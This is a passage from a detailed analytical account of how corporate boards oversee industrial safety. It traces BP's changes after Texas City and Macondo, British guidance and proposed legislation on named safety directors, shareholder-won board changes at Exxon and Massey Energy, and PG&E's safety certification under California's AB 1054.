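The safety committee met nine times in 2010, more often than the year before, mainly because it was reviewing BP's response to the blowout. It also cancelled planned visits to other sites. BP's internal investigation had produced 26 recommendations, and the committee arranged for the company's safety auditors to report on them every quarter. In July the board created a separate Gulf of Mexico committee, which also met nine times by the end of the year. It dealt with the clean-up, lawsuits, compensation claims and BP's reputation. This was meant to keep those subjects away from the safety committee, since they can easily displace work on prevention when a company's survival is at risk.

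On 8 November 2010 Admiral Frank "Skip" Bowman joined the board and the safety committee. He had headed the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme and, like Wilson, had served on the Baker Panel. Bowman came closer than anyone before him to what the CSB had requested, since he had a vote, a seat on the safety committee and a career in preventing catastrophic failures. His appointment filled the gap in safety expertise, but he had never run a refinery or drilled a well, so much of the gap in industry knowledge remained.

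In its Macondo volume, dated 17 April 2016, the CSB still wrote of BP's "resistance" to appointing an expert director. Less than six weeks later, it voted that BP had met the purpose of the recommendation. Of the three measures it accepted, only the extra directors were clearly new. BP already had versions of the other two, an outside refinery expert and regular reviews of indicators, when the Macondo well blew out.

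BP's management changes probably had a more direct effect than any board appointment. Bob Dudley, who replaced Hayward as chief executive, created a Safety & Operational Risk division that reported directly to him. It had what BP called "decision and intervention rights" over the company's technical and operational work, including major investments. An executive with that power can stop a job on the day it becomes dangerous, while a non-executive director might not hear of it until the next quarterly meeting. Because the division answered to the chief executive, the safety committee took responsibility for checking that it had enough resources.

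Courts and regulators then required more outside oversight of BP. In November 2012, BP agreed to plead guilty to criminal charges over the deaths. The plea agreement required it to accept a process safety monitor for its deep-water drilling in the Gulf and an ethics monitor. These monitors were better placed than Wilson because they covered the business in which the disaster had happened and because BP could not end the arrangement without breaking a criminal settlement. A further agreement required BP to report each year to the US Environmental Protection Agency. Its report for 2015 (BP, 2016) covered corporate governance and process safety, with an independent auditor's findings attached.

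Dudley also made safety the sole measure for employees' bonuses in the last quarter of 2010. This clearly signalled that safety was a priority, but it covered only one quarter, and the effect of such bonuses depends on how a company measures safety.

Transocean's bonuses for 2010 illustrate this. Safety determined 20% of them and financial results 70%, and the safety portion depended mostly on injuries and dropped objects. By those measures 2010 was the best year in the company's history, and Transocean paid bonuses accordingly, although nine of the 11 men killed on the Deepwater Horizon were its employees. The chief executive apologised after a public outcry. The board's health, safety and environment committee met once in 2010, while its audit committee met 17 times. By 2014 Transocean had raised the safety share of bonuses to 30% and tied it to process safety events such as fires, explosions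 and uncontrolled releases.

### The safety record since

BP's published safety figures were improving before the blowout. In the annual report for 2009, Hayward highlighted a 20% fall in the injury rate in a single year. Oil spills of a barrel or more had dropped from 340 in 2007 to 234, and the refining business reported 90% fewer major incidents than in 2005. The CSB pointed out that BP did not give shareholders the number of major incidents behind that percentage or any comparison with other companies. Even complete figures would have been a poor guide to the risk at Macondo, because they counted past accidents, mostly in other parts of the business.

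The industry's Tier 1 and Tier 2 categories, which date from 2010, allow a better comparison. BP's count of Tier 1 events, the most serious kind, fell steeply in the early 2010s and has stayed far below its starting level. This is the most encouraging evidence for the company, and it is what we would expect if the second round of changes had worked.

It fits several other explanations too. BP sold a great deal of property to pay for the spill, including oil fields, and in 2013 it sold the Texas City and Carson refineries, so a leak at Texas City now counts against another company. These sales would have lowered BP's total even if none of its remaining plants had become safer. A rate adjusted for hours worked corrects for some of this, but not for the possibility that BP sold its more troublesome plants.

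The 2021 reclassification of acid spills distorts comparisons between later years and earlier ones. Adding Tier 1 and Tier 2 events together removes that distortion, but it gives a small leak the same weight as a fatal explosion.

BP was also under outside pressure in the years when its safety record improved most. It was completing repairs under its settlement with OSHA, preparing for or working under court-ordered monitors, and paying for an accident that had cut its share price by 48% in about two months. Almost any board would have spent heavily on safety in those circumstances. Bowman may well have helped the directors spend the money better, but event counts cannot show that, and BP's annual reports mostly describe the committee's meetings, visits and topics rather than decisions that a director changed.

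The committee had changed again by the early 2020s. It was now the safety and sustainability committee, and its agenda covered BP's climate and social goals as well as process safety. Its members already divided their time between safety and other subjects in 2010. Leaving aside the hours spent on the Gulf, safety and operational risk took up only 42% of that year's agenda, down from 51% the year before.

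On 20 September 2022 a fire at the Toledo refinery in Ohio killed two BP employees, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey. Flammable liquid had escaped from a drum during a plant upset, formed a vapour cloud and ignited, much as had happened at Texas City. Toledo was one of the five refineries that the Baker Panel had examined and Wilson had monitored. In the panel's survey, its operators had been among the most distrustful of management. The survey took place sixteen years before the fire, too long to link the two directly, but the refinery had received as much attention from BP's board and its experts as almost any plant in the company. BP had already agreed to sell its half of Toledo to its partner, Cenovus, and completed the sale in early 2023, so BP's later event counts exclude the refinery.

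## Britain's call for a named safety director and the guidance that followed

When the CSB asked BP to appoint an expert director in 2007, it noted that British guidance already encouraged boards to name a health and safety director. Britain had by then been trying this for almost six years with employers of every kind, not only those that had just had a disaster. The appointments were voluntary, so the British experience tests how much a government can achieve through guidance alone.

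### The 2001 guidance

The Health and Safety Commission set policy on workplace safety, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforced the law. In July 2001 the Commission published *Directors' responsibilities for health and safety*, which gave boards five action points. The first four were to accept publicly that the board led on safety, make sure each member did the same, consider safety in every decision and involve workers. The fifth was to stay informed, and for this the Commission recommended that every board name one of its members as health and safety director.

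The Commission set few conditions for the role. The director was to have "the necessary competence", but the Commission did not define it or ask for experience of the company's main hazards. The director did not have to be independent of management. The chairman or chief executive could take the role, and a company could comply by adding the title to an existing executive's job. The CSB later asked BP for much more, but the Commission's guidance covered hospitals and hotels as well as refineries.

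The guidance was voluntary, but inspectors could cite it as good practice, and an employer that followed it would normally be doing enough to comply with the law.

Fidderman's *Directors take safety on board* reports that HSE received 462 responses to the draft, 81% of which supported having guidance. The two main business lobbies, the Institute of Directors and the Confederation of British Industry (CBI), still objected to the named director. *Britain* (Hodge, 2002), an article on the World Socialist Web Site, quotes their replies. The Institute warned that the post might be very hard to fill and that smaller firms would find it costly. Both groups feared that a named director would make the rest of the board feel less responsible.

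In 2000 the government announced that it intended to write directors' safety responsibilities into law. Fidderman noted that by the time the guidance appeared, an HSE official said there were no plans to legislate, and the Commission's chairman promised only to monitor the guidance's effect closely.

### What companies reported

HSE commissioned surveys of large public and private organisations in 2001, 2003 and 2005. The share that said they directed health and safety at board level rose from 58% to 66% and then to 79%, according to HSE's *Health and safety responsibilities of company directors and management board members*. The 2003 sample of 400 included companies from the FTSE 350, the largest on the London Stock Exchange. The main reasons organisations gave for directing safety from the board were that it was best practice and that the board held the power. They thought having a safety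 director showed leadership and commitment and helped improve performance, according to *HSE reports increase in corporate responsibility for health and safety* (2003).

A board that handled safety collectively could also have answered yes to having board-level direction, so the share that had appointed a named director may have been lower.

In October 2007 the Commission and the Institute of Directors replaced the 2001 text with joint guidance, *Leading health and safety at work*. The Institute, which had opposed the named director six years earlier, now led the steering group, which included nominees of the CBI and the Trades Union Congress (HSE, 2007). The emphasis moved towards the whole board. HSE's *Frequently asked questions* about the guidance calls it "good practice" to have a board member responsible for safety, which is milder than recommending that every board appoint one. The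 revised edition of *Leading health and safety at work* (HSE, 2013) states that protecting workers and the public "must be led by the board".

HSE then had researchers telephone 1,600 directors of organisations with at least five employees, a much broader sample than in the earlier surveys of large organisations. Day's *Health, work and director leadership* reports that by the third quarter of 2008 only 25% of the directors had heard of the new guidance, and half of those had read it. Health and safety was on the board's agenda at 65% of organisations, but only 4% had put it there since the guidance came out. More boards (88%) monitored sickness absence and workplace health, perhaps because sick leave costs employers money every week, but absence figures are a poor guide to the chance of an explosion.

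All these figures are self-reported. The directors knew which answer reflected well on them, and nobody checked the answers against minutes, budgets or injury records. Even an honest yes could mean anything from a detailed review to a five-minute discussion at the end of a meeting. HSE evidently recognised this problem, because it commissioned *Director leadership behaviour research*, which used interviews at 30 of the organisations to find out what directors meant when they said they had acted and whether anything had changed on the shop floor.

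The surveys also could not show why the numbers rose. In the same years, Parliament was debating a new offence of corporate manslaughter, and the public still remembered several fatal rail crashes. A company might have put a director in charge of safety because its lawyers advised it to.

A director named as responsible for safety may also know little about it. Personnel Today reported that when the insurer Norwich Union polled 130 companies, more than four in ten could not show that their nominated director had any recognised safety qualification. The insurer's risk business offered training, so it had a reason to publicise the gap, and a director can learn about hazards without a certificate. Still, the result is unsurprising, because the guidance did not define competence.

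### The argument over a legal duty

Two Labour MPs tried to replace the voluntary approach with law. On 25 March 2003 Ross Cranston introduced a Bill to require every public company to appoint a health and safety director and name that person in its annual report. All directors would have had to take effective steps to see that the company obeyed safety law. Hansard (2003), the official record of Parliament, shows that the proposal was mild. It contained no new penalties, and directors would have owed the duties to the company, which alone could enforce them. Since directors normally decide whether their company sues, they would mostly have been responsible for enforcing their own duties.

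Stephen Hepburn's Bill of 2005 would have given directors a general duty to take reasonable steps on safety. It would also have required large companies to have an "information director" to tell the rest of the board about deaths, injuries and breaches of the law. In Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (2005), Hepburn argued mainly that the law was inconsistent, because a director who mismanaged a company's finances could go to prison for seven years while one whose gross negligence killed an employee could walk free.

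Section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 already made a director guilty of a company's safety offence if it resulted from the director's consent, connivance or neglect. Hepburn claimed that prosecutors could not use section 37 against negligent directors, because the safety duties belonged to the company and directors could hide behind it. He overstated this, since by his own figures courts had convicted 23 directors. But that was few for a period with about 620 workplace deaths, and he put the average fine at £6,500.

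He also called the voluntary guidance "worthless" and said that fewer than half of companies reported on safety to their boards. HSE's surveys gave a higher figure, but only for large organisations, and most of Britain's roughly 3.7 million companies were small. A committee of MPs had already recommended binding duties. The Construction Confederation, which represented employers in one of the most dangerous industries, supported the Bill's principles.

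Ministers preferred to wait rather than legislate, and neither Bill became law. In 2004 Jane Kennedy, a minister, told Parliament that research had found that the voluntary approach was working and further legislation was unnecessary, according to Hansard. At that point a third of the large organisations surveyed still did not direct safety at board level.

The directors seemed less worried than their lobbyists. In HSE's three surveys, a majority thought it would be useful to define their duties in law, and only a small minority volunteered that this might deter people from becoming directors or turn safety into an exercise in avoiding liability. The comparison is biased towards legal duties, because few directors had suggested them until asked, and more might have agreed with the drawbacks if interviewers had asked about those directly too.

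The dispute continued after the 2007 guidance. Rita Donaghy, who led an inquiry into construction deaths, recommended "positive duties on directors", as Brightmine's *MPs call HSE to account once again* reported. In 2009 MPs found that boards' commitment to safety was still weak, but they agreed to wait for HSE's evaluation before demanding legislation, according to Paton's *MPs say more could be done to promote health and safety* (2009). Opponents replied that the existing law was getting tougher, since prosecutors were using section 37 more often and a recent Act had added the threat of prison, according to SHP's *MP seeks positive H and S duties for directors*.

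Both sides had thin evidence. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) cited a rise in workplace deaths from 217 to 241 in one year as proof that voluntary guidance would fail, but one year's change is too little evidence to prove that. In April 2011 HSE's board judged the evidence "inconclusive on the need for new law" and left the guidance voluntary. The surveys probably couldn't have settled the matter, because Britain had no comparable group of companies under a legal duty.

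### Buncefield and the demand for expertise

On Sunday 11 December 2005, nine months after the Texas City explosion, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hemel Hempstead, north of London, and the petrol formed a vapour cloud that exploded. The fire burned for several days and injured 43 people, but nobody died. Courts convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*. The OECD put the total cost of the accident at more than €1.25 billion.

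Investigators blamed leadership as well as equipment. Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Begins In the Board Room* recounts that the procedures for filling tanks were deficient and that staff did not follow them properly, even though independent auditors had examined the procedures.

Regulators, trade associations and unions formed the Process Safety Leadership Group (PSLG) to work on the lessons. Its *PSLG Principles of Process Safety Leadership* (2009) called for at least one board member to be "fully conversant in process safety management". That person should advise the board on how well the company is controlling its risks and how the board's decisions would affect them. This improved on the 2001 guidance, which had asked for a named person without saying what that person should know. It also combined an assigned role with relevant expertise, which the Baker Panel and the CSB had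 proposed separately to BP in 2007.

The signatories did not require the knowledgeable director to be independent. *Leadership matters* (Hynds, Chambers and Prout, 2021) describes companies that gave the role to their operations director or to an executive in charge of health, safety and environment. An operations director probably understands the plant better than anyone else on the board, but also has production targets to meet and may be the person whose decisions most need challenging.

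Companies with boards outside Britain could comply more easily, because the principles passed the duty to show leadership to their most senior managers in Britain. Those managers may know the site well but have little say over the investment it needs.

The principles are not law, though HSE signed them and planned a programme of inspections of process safety leadership for 2021–22. All the original signatories signed again in 2025. Gus Carroll, who chairs a British forum on major accident hazards, was less satisfied with what companies had done in the meantime. Carroll's *Two Decades After Buncefield, Leadership Remains the True Safety System* draws on more than 30 HSE interventions over three years and a survey of more than 90 oil and gas operators. Senior leaders knew they were responsible for major hazards, reviewed the risks regularly and had indicators. But most had no structured training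 in process safety and developed the skill on their own initiative, so a company can commit to having a director who understands process safety and still have no reliable way to train one.

### The OECD's advice to every senior leader

In June 2012 the OECD published its guidance for the chemical, oil and other high-hazard industries. Its experts came from companies such as Shell and DuPont, from trade associations, and from regulators including HSE. They defined senior leaders as chief executives, presidents, executive and non-executive board members, and anyone else with the authority to influence an organisation's direction and culture.

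The OECD identified some recurring failures of leadership in past accidents. Leaders had not recognised that things were out of control, often because people at various levels lacked competence. They had made strategic decisions with little or no information about safety, and had not understood the full consequences of changes, including reorganisations. In the OECD's view, leaders could delegate process safety tasks but would always remain accountable for them.

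Much of the advice consists of questions for leaders to ask themselves. One is whether they seek out bad news as well as good. Another is how they would first react if an operator shut down a plant that was expensive to run. This second question is useful because a leader who would be angry about the lost production has probably already taught operators not to shut plants down.

The OECD also described organisations that run for long periods with few errors. They investigate at the slightest sign of trouble and accept far more false alarms than most of the process industry would. For a board, this means approving stoppages that turn out to be unnecessary and not punishing the people who ordered them.

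The approach is weak because it relies on self-assessment. John Dow, the chairman at Pike River, was comfortable with his board's safety reports and might well have rated himself highly. The guidance also defines leaders so broadly that chief executives and non-executive directors face the same questions, though their powers differ greatly.

### Why the CSB wrote guidance for offshore boards

After the Macondo blowout, the CSB recommended in April 2016 that the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which regulates offshore drilling, issue official guidance for the boards of American offshore companies. The bureau replied in March 2017 that the law governing offshore drilling gave it no authority to do this. In later emails it suggested four other bodies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Treasury, and then the industry's trade associations. It added that it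 was unlikely to act soon, given its other priorities.

The CSB answered that the four bodies did not deal with safety and that nobody needs regulatory power to publish voluntary advice. On 14 November 2017 it closed the recommendation, judging the response unacceptable, and said it would write the guidance itself, partly to show that this could be done without regulatory power. The CSB had a good case, because the bureau had already published a statement of the safety culture it expected from offshore companies, starting with their leaders' commitment. Still, the bureau's advice would have carried more weight than the CSB's, because the bureau inspects rigs.

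In the finished guidance, the CSB recommends an expert director and a "board champion". Besides raising process safety at meetings, the champion should visit sites regularly in person, hear about incidents as they unfold, and lead oversight of process safety "on behalf of the board". A director who did all this would depend less on management's summaries than BP's safety committee did before Macondo.

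The idea of a champion had come partly from Britain. The Health and Safety Commission used the term in its 2001 draft but dropped it from the final text. In 2008, Britain's Chemical Industries Association recommended a board champion for process safety, and the CSB drew attention to that advice.

Day reported that Judith Hackitt, who chaired HSE, preferred a thorough review every three or six months to a monthly glance at lagging indicators. The CSB's monthly briefings avoid that weakness if they cover overdue inspections and failed barriers instead of injury rates.

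### Whether one safety director lets the others disengage

In its reply to the Commission's 2001 proposals, the Institute of Directors had raised the main objection, that there was a "risk of dilution" if one person became the "sole guardian" of safety. It also thought that person might become a scapegoat. The CBI wanted everyone to "own" safety standards. The worry about dilution is reasonable because directors have little time and too much to read, and a colleague with a safety title gives them an excuse to skip the safety papers. They may also defer to that colleague when they should be asking basic questions.

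Under the guidance, the whole board stays responsible. The Commission wrote in 2001 that the role must not detract from the duties of other directors or of the board, and HSE still tells chief executives and other directors that they are all collectively responsible. The CSB also wants the entire board to know the most serious process safety risks and what management is doing about them. Hodge thought the Commission's version was a mess, because everybody would be responsible but one person would take the blame. HSE, however, says the title alone does not make a director guilty, though directors who neglect safety responsibilities they have accepted may commit an offence if the company breaks the law as a result.

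Making every director responsible for safety does not ensure that they all stay interested in it, though, and the British surveys did not establish whether directors paid less attention after a colleague took the title. The histories of BP and Pike River give less support than one might expect to the objection that naming one director lets the others disengage. Before the Texas City explosion, BP's board had no designated safety director to whom the others could leave the subject, and it still failed to oversee the risk of a major accident. At Pike River, the safety committee stopped meeting separately while, by Dow's account, the whole board was taking more interest in safety. Shared responsibility can also mean that no particular director has the job of asking for a missing report.

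Hepburn expected a named director to have the opposite effect, because colleagues who had received regular reports could no longer say they hadn't known. That depends on the reports arriving and on the other directors having to respond. Campaigners drafted rules for both in Hazards' *Health and Safety (Director Duties) Bill*, a mock Bill written to show what Parliament could pass. It would have required the safety director to report to the other directors at least four times a year and tell them promptly about any significant failure. The others would have had to supply the information the safety director needed and take account of the advice they received.

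## Exxon and Massey Energy: board changes won by shareholders

Shareholders can vote against a company's directors or sue them, whereas the CSB and Britain's Health and Safety Commission could only recommend changes to a board. Investors threatened Exxon with a hostile vote after an oil spill in 1989, and sued the directors of the coal company Massey Energy in 2007. Both companies agreed within a year to change their boards.

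### The pension funds and Exxon

On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska. It spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil and polluted more than 700 miles of shoreline, according to Mattera's *Exxon Mobil*, a critical profile of the company. On 4 May Exxon's president, Lee Raymond, met officials of New York pension funds that owned 6 million Exxon shares. There were five funds according to Stars and Stripes' *Exxon exhorted to clean up its act* (1989), but three according to another report. Harrison Goldin, New York City's comptroller, who managed the city's pension investments, led the group. The funds made five demands and threatened to vote against the Exxon managers on the board at the annual meeting on 18 May.

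Exxon yielded to pressure from shareholders about a week after the meeting with Raymond. The Los Angeles Times' *Exxon, at Shareholders' Urging, Vows New Environment Policies* reported that the company would appoint "a person with an environmental background" to its board and recommend a board committee to review its policies on worker safety and the environment. A spokesman for the consumer group Citizen Action called these steps "window dressing".

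The funds owned too few shares to win the vote on their own. They held less than half of 1% of Exxon's nearly 1.3 billion shares. California's two big public pension funds owned another 13.5 million, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Funds Push Care for Environment*, but together all these funds would have had only about 1.5%. Anthony Shorris, one of the New York officials, said public scrutiny gave them far more influence than their shares did.

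Shareholders can demand a new director and back the demand with a vote, but this was not obviously the most useful thing to demand from Exxon. Raymond conceded that the company had disbanded a nine-man environmental group at its headquarters several years earlier to save money, though he said its operating units had taken over the group's authority. In April the funds had discussed restoring the group, but they left it out of their five demands. Nine full-time specialists could have examined how Exxon ran its tankers and answered a new director's questions.

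### Exxon chooses an oceanographer

Campaigners wanted an environmental advocate on Exxon's board. Some planned to nominate the actor Robert Redford at the annual meeting even though he had said he would not serve, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Exxon Board Has Stars in Its Eyes*. By July environmentalists were suggesting more plausible candidates, including Gaylord Nelson, a former senator who had introduced the first bills to ban the pesticide DDT. Exxon's spokesman said the new director would need "acumen in financial and business matters", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Greening of the Boardroom* (1989). Carl Pope of the Sierra Club stressed expertise, because an outside director who doubts management's figures has to know where the pitfalls are. Ann Notthoff of the Natural Resources Defense Council wondered whether even a committed environmentalist would "really help shape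 policy".

She had some reason to wonder. Russell Train, the chairman of the World Wildlife Fund and another suggested candidate, had been a director of the chemical company Union Carbide since 1977. In 1984 a gas leak at its Indian subsidiary's pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people.

Later in 1989 Exxon appointed John Steele, a marine scientist who had become director of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts in 1977. Exxon's guidelines for choosing outside directors, as described in its *Proxy Statement* (1994), gave considerable weight to experience of managing a large and complex organisation. As head of a research institute, Steele had this experience, which a campaigner may lack. Randolph Bromery, the geologist who chaired the nominating committee in 1994, was also a member of Woods Hole's corporation, so Exxon may have found Steele through one of its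 own directors.

Mattera reports that many environmental groups were not entirely satisfied with the choice, but gives no reasons. Most likely, they wanted a director who would advocate for the environment, while Exxon had promised only one with an environmental background. In September 1989 a coalition of investors and environmental groups published the Valdez Principles, a code of conduct for companies. It called for an environmental representative on corporate boards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Environmentalists Unveil List of ‘Valdez Principles’*. Exxon had never agreed to a director who would represent a constituency. Friends of the Earth tried again at the annual meeting in April 1990 by proposing Nelson. Exxon's chairman, Lawrence Rawl, replied that Nelson was 74, four years over the retirement age for directors, and was not going to win anyway. Lippman (1990) reported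 in *Shareholders Back Exxon in Balloting* that none of the shareholders' proposals that day won as much as 10% of the vote.

Another limit matters more for safety. Although Steele knew about the sea, he had not made his career in tankers, pipelines or refineries, where oil spills begin.

### What Exxon's committee did

Steele sat on the board's Public Issues Committee, which reviewed how Exxon handled "public issues of significance", including their effects on the environment, safety and health. Its six members met three times in 1993. They considered reports on operating units' reviews of environmental and safety activities, and toured sites to see how staff prevented spills. At least two of the six were Exxon executives, although Exxon did not allow employees on its audit committee. One of the executives, Robert Wilhelm, was responsible for refining and transportation worldwide, so he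 helped oversee operations that he ran.

Exxon gave Steele no stated responsibility for safety or the environment beyond his place on this committee, which a retired pharmaceutical executive chaired. Steele left the board in April 1997 because he had reached the age limit of 70. Exxon's *Notice of Annual Meeting April 30, 1997 and Proxy Statement* (1997) described that year's seven outside nominees as including business executives and an economist, but mentioned no scientist. Exxon seems to have treated Steele's place as an ordinary board seat, although the press had called it an "environmental seat".

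There is little evidence either way on whether Steele changed anything. The proxy statements record his attendance and the committee's meetings and tours, but no decision that he influenced. Exxon had two other serious accidents within months of the spill, but both came too soon after Steele's appointment to count against him. An explosion at its Baton Rouge refinery killed two men in December 1989, and an underwater pipeline in New Jersey began leaking heating oil on New Year's Day 1990. The pipeline leaked about 600,000 gallons over six hours because operators doubted the alarm. Any later improvement might be due more to the cost of the spill, for which Exxon set aside $1.68 billion in 1989 and agreed to a $100 million criminal fine in 1991.

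The funds found it hard to follow up. Goldin had warned in 1989 that they would watch Exxon closely and could still vote against management in 1991 or 1992. But by March 1990 Elizabeth Holtzman had replaced him as comptroller. That month she and the managers of public funds in California and Massachusetts wrote to Rawl expressing "increasing alarm" and asking for a meeting. Exxon called the request "premature", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Exxon's Rawl Won't Meet With Shareholders* (1990).

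In 2017, under pressure from shareholders to add a scientist to its board, ExxonMobil again chose a former head of Woods Hole, the atmospheric scientist Susan Avery. Inside Climate News' *Exxon's Nod to Climate Change* reported that the company's harshest critics called the appointment an empty gesture.

### The lawsuit against Massey's directors

Massey Energy was the largest coal producer in Central Appalachia. One of its shareholders was the Manville Personal Injury Settlement Trust, which pays people harmed by Johns-Manville's asbestos products. In July 2007 the trust brought a derivative suit in West Virginia against Don Blankenship, Massey's chairman, chief executive and president, and against other directors and officers. The trust accused them of a "conscious failure" to make the company obey the law, and cited a federal water pollution case and penalties over the deaths of two miners.

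Massey settled, and a judge approved the terms on 25 June 2008. The company had to create a Safety and Environmental Committee of the board to report to the full board every quarter on compliance with mine safety law. It also agreed to appoint one vice president for best safety practices and another for best environmental practices, and to publish an annual social responsibility report. Motley Rice (2008), the trust's law firm, called these significant structural changes.

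Massey's committee had a much clearer job than Steele did, with a defined subject and a timetable, both approved by a court. But it reported to a board that Blankenship chaired, and the new vice presidents worked in a company he ran. Published accounts of the settlement do not mention any power to close a mine, send in outside inspectors or discipline an executive.

### A dominant chief executive

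Leo Strine, a Delaware judge, had to decide whether to block Massey's sale. In *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* (2011), he set out the facts he thought a trial would probably establish. Most of Massey's directors were independent, but Blankenship was "by any measure, a high profile and dominant CEO". A senior subordinate called his style autocratic. Blankenship believed he understood miners' safety better than the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which inspects American mines.

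In 2005 Blankenship sent a memo telling the heads of his underground mines to ignore any request to do anything except "run coal", such as building overcasts, which are part of the ventilation system that clears methane from a mine. Days later he wrote that he had not meant to put profits ahead of safety. In 2007 a jury awarded $2 million to a former Massey safety inspector who said the company had fired him for reporting violations to MSHA. The new committee needed information from Massey's employees, but Strine thought they could rationally conclude that anyone who wanted to keep a job or win promotion should not question the priority of profits over safety.

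Better information might not have been enough. Directors at BP and Pike River could say that managers had not told them important things. Massey's directors had less of an excuse. Strine found that management had fought its regulators "with board knowledge" and had come to treat accusations of serious safety violations as normal. The directors had plenty of warning in 2008 alone. In January Massey agreed to pay $20 million over about 4,500 alleged breaches of its water permits, and in December it pleaded guilty to criminal charges over a 2006 fire that had killed two men at its Aracoma mine. Reports then emerged that one of Blankenship's troubleshooters had told him about unsafe conditions there six days before the fire.

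Massey's market value grew from $758 million in 2000 to about $3.5 billion in 2010. Its directors would have found it hard to overrule a chief executive with those results, no matter how many quarterly reports they received.

### Upper Big Branch

On 5 April 2010, less than two years after the settlement, an explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. MSHA had issued 515 citations and orders there in 2009. In May 2011, an independent panel appointed by the state's governor published a report whose title called the explosion "a failure of basic coal mine safety practices". MSHA reached a similar conclusion that December, finding that a small methane fire had grown into a huge coal dust explosion because Massey had not ventilated the mine properly or spread enough crushed limestone to keep the dust from burning. West Virginia's mine safety office broadly agreed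 about the cause in 2012.

MSHA also found that managers had recorded some hazards in an internal production log but left them out of the official safety record that inspectors and miners could see. If the committee's quarterly reports drew on the official record, they would have understated the danger. But the directors could have known something was wrong without the internal log, because their committee oversaw compliance and federal inspectors were finding about ten violations a week at the mine.

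Within two weeks of the explosion, the Manville trust sued again, according to Claims Journal (2010). The defendants were Blankenship, the board, a former director and four top executives.

Blankenship remained chief executive until December 2010, eight months after the explosion. The safety committee had no power to dismiss him, though the full board could have done so at any time. In 2015 a federal jury convicted him of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, and he served a year in prison.

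### The sale of Massey

In January 2011 Massey's directors agreed to sell the company to Alpha Natural Resources, a competitor with a better safety reputation. Some shareholders asked Strine to stop the sale because the board had not tried to value their legal claims against the directors. He thought they had probably stated a valid claim that the directors had breached their duty of oversight, according to Delaware Business Court Insider (2011). But he let the shareholders vote on the sale, partly because he doubted the claims were worth much compared with the company. To win, the shareholders would have had to prove that the directors had a wrongful state of mind, and insurers might have refused to pay if they proved it. Even the wealthier directors could not have covered a large judgment themselves.

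The sale went through and the claims passed to Alpha. In 2017, another judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the suit, *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation*, because the shareholders had lost their right to pursue it when they gave up their Massey shares. The claim that Massey's directors had failed in their oversight never went to trial in Delaware.

On the day Massey's board approved the sale to Alpha, the offer was worth 27% more than Massey's share price on the day of the explosion. Investors usually argue for safety by pointing out that accidents are expensive, as Holtzman and her colleagues did when they warned Exxon's chairman about "enormous potential financial liabilities". But Massey's investors could still come out ahead after an explosion that killed 29 miners and cost the company a mine, so investors can't be relied on to press for safety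 in every case.

### What each bargain left out

Exxon's shareholders won a director, Steele, who had no stated mandate. Massey's won a committee that had a mandate but no power over the chief executive, Blankenship. Exxon's arrangement would have been easier to fix. Steele might have become a useful director, even without experience of tankers, if he had been given some staff and a duty to report on spills every quarter. Adding a mining expert to Massey's committee would have helped less, because the committee would still have had no power over Blankenship. It needed either its own inspectors and the authority to suspend work in a mine, or a board willing to replace him.

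Both groups of shareholders also gave up their leverage in return for a promise. The pension funds dropped their threat before the 1989 annual meeting, and the Manville trust ended its first lawsuit. As reported, neither agreement included an independent monitor, like the one the Baker Panel recommended for BP, who could have told shareholders in time to act whether the company was keeping its promise.

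## Pacific Gas and Electric: safety experience on the board required by law

A 2019 California law gave the state's large electric companies a financial reason to put people with safety experience on their boards. Britain had only recommended a named safety director, and investors in Exxon and Massey had won promises they could not easily enforce. A California utility has to show every year that it has a qualifying board committee, or it loses protection against the cost of wildfires. The state passed the law while its largest utility, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), was bankrupt because of fires its equipment had started.

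### A safety committee before the fire

On 9 September 2010 a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco. The explosion killed eight people and injured 66, according to KTVU's *CPUC orders PG&E to implement 60 safety improvement recommendations*. The pipe had a defective weld, PG&E's records wrongly listed it as seamless, and the company had not properly inspected or repaired it. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates PG&E, later recalled that federal investigators had blamed a prolonged "organizational failure".

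PG&E changed its leadership first. According to its testimony to the CPUC, it hired an experienced utility executive as chairman and chief executive in 2011, added directors with "significant utility experience" and created a board committee for nuclear power, operations and safety. BP had taken longer to make similar changes after Texas City.

Accidents continued, and in August 2015 the CPUC began investigating whether PG&E's culture and governance put safety first. The following year a federal jury convicted the company of breaking pipeline safety law and obstructing the San Bruno investigation. A judge put it on five years' probation from January 2017, under an outside monitor.

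The CPUC's consultants, NorthStar Consulting Group, delivered their review, *Assessment of Pacific Gas and Electric Corporation*, in May 2017. The CPUC did not order PG&E to carry out the review's 60 recommendations, which covered management, field operations, budgeting and training, until 29 November 2018. One was to develop a comprehensive safety strategy, according to YubaNet's *PUC orders PG&E to implement recommendations to improve its safety culture*.

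Three weeks before that order, a worn hook had broken on an old PG&E transmission tower and started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 and later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. Like BP before the Texas City explosion, PG&E had a board safety committee at the time of the disaster, and its directors had more experience of their industry than BP's did.

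In December 2018 the CPUC opened a new phase of its investigation to examine how PG&E was governed. CPUC's *PG&E Safety Culture Investigation* lists questions about the board first. PG&E replaced most of its directors the following April, after Governor Gavin Newsom complained that its investors were favouring financiers who knew too little about utility operations and safety. One of the new directors, Cheryl Campbell, had run the gas business of another utility, Xcel Energy, and now chairs the safety committee, according to Fintool's *Cheryl Campbell*.

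### A certificate that is worth money

Newsom signed the new law, Assembly Bill 1054, on 12 July 2019. It set up a Wildfire Fund, which utilities and their customers finance, to cover damage from fires that utility equipment starts (Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 1054 analysis* (2019)). It also created a yearly safety certificate.

1. The utility documents that it meets seven conditions. One is a board safety committee. Others include an approved plan for preventing wildfires, an approved pay structure for executives, and an agreement to act on the findings of its latest safety culture assessment.
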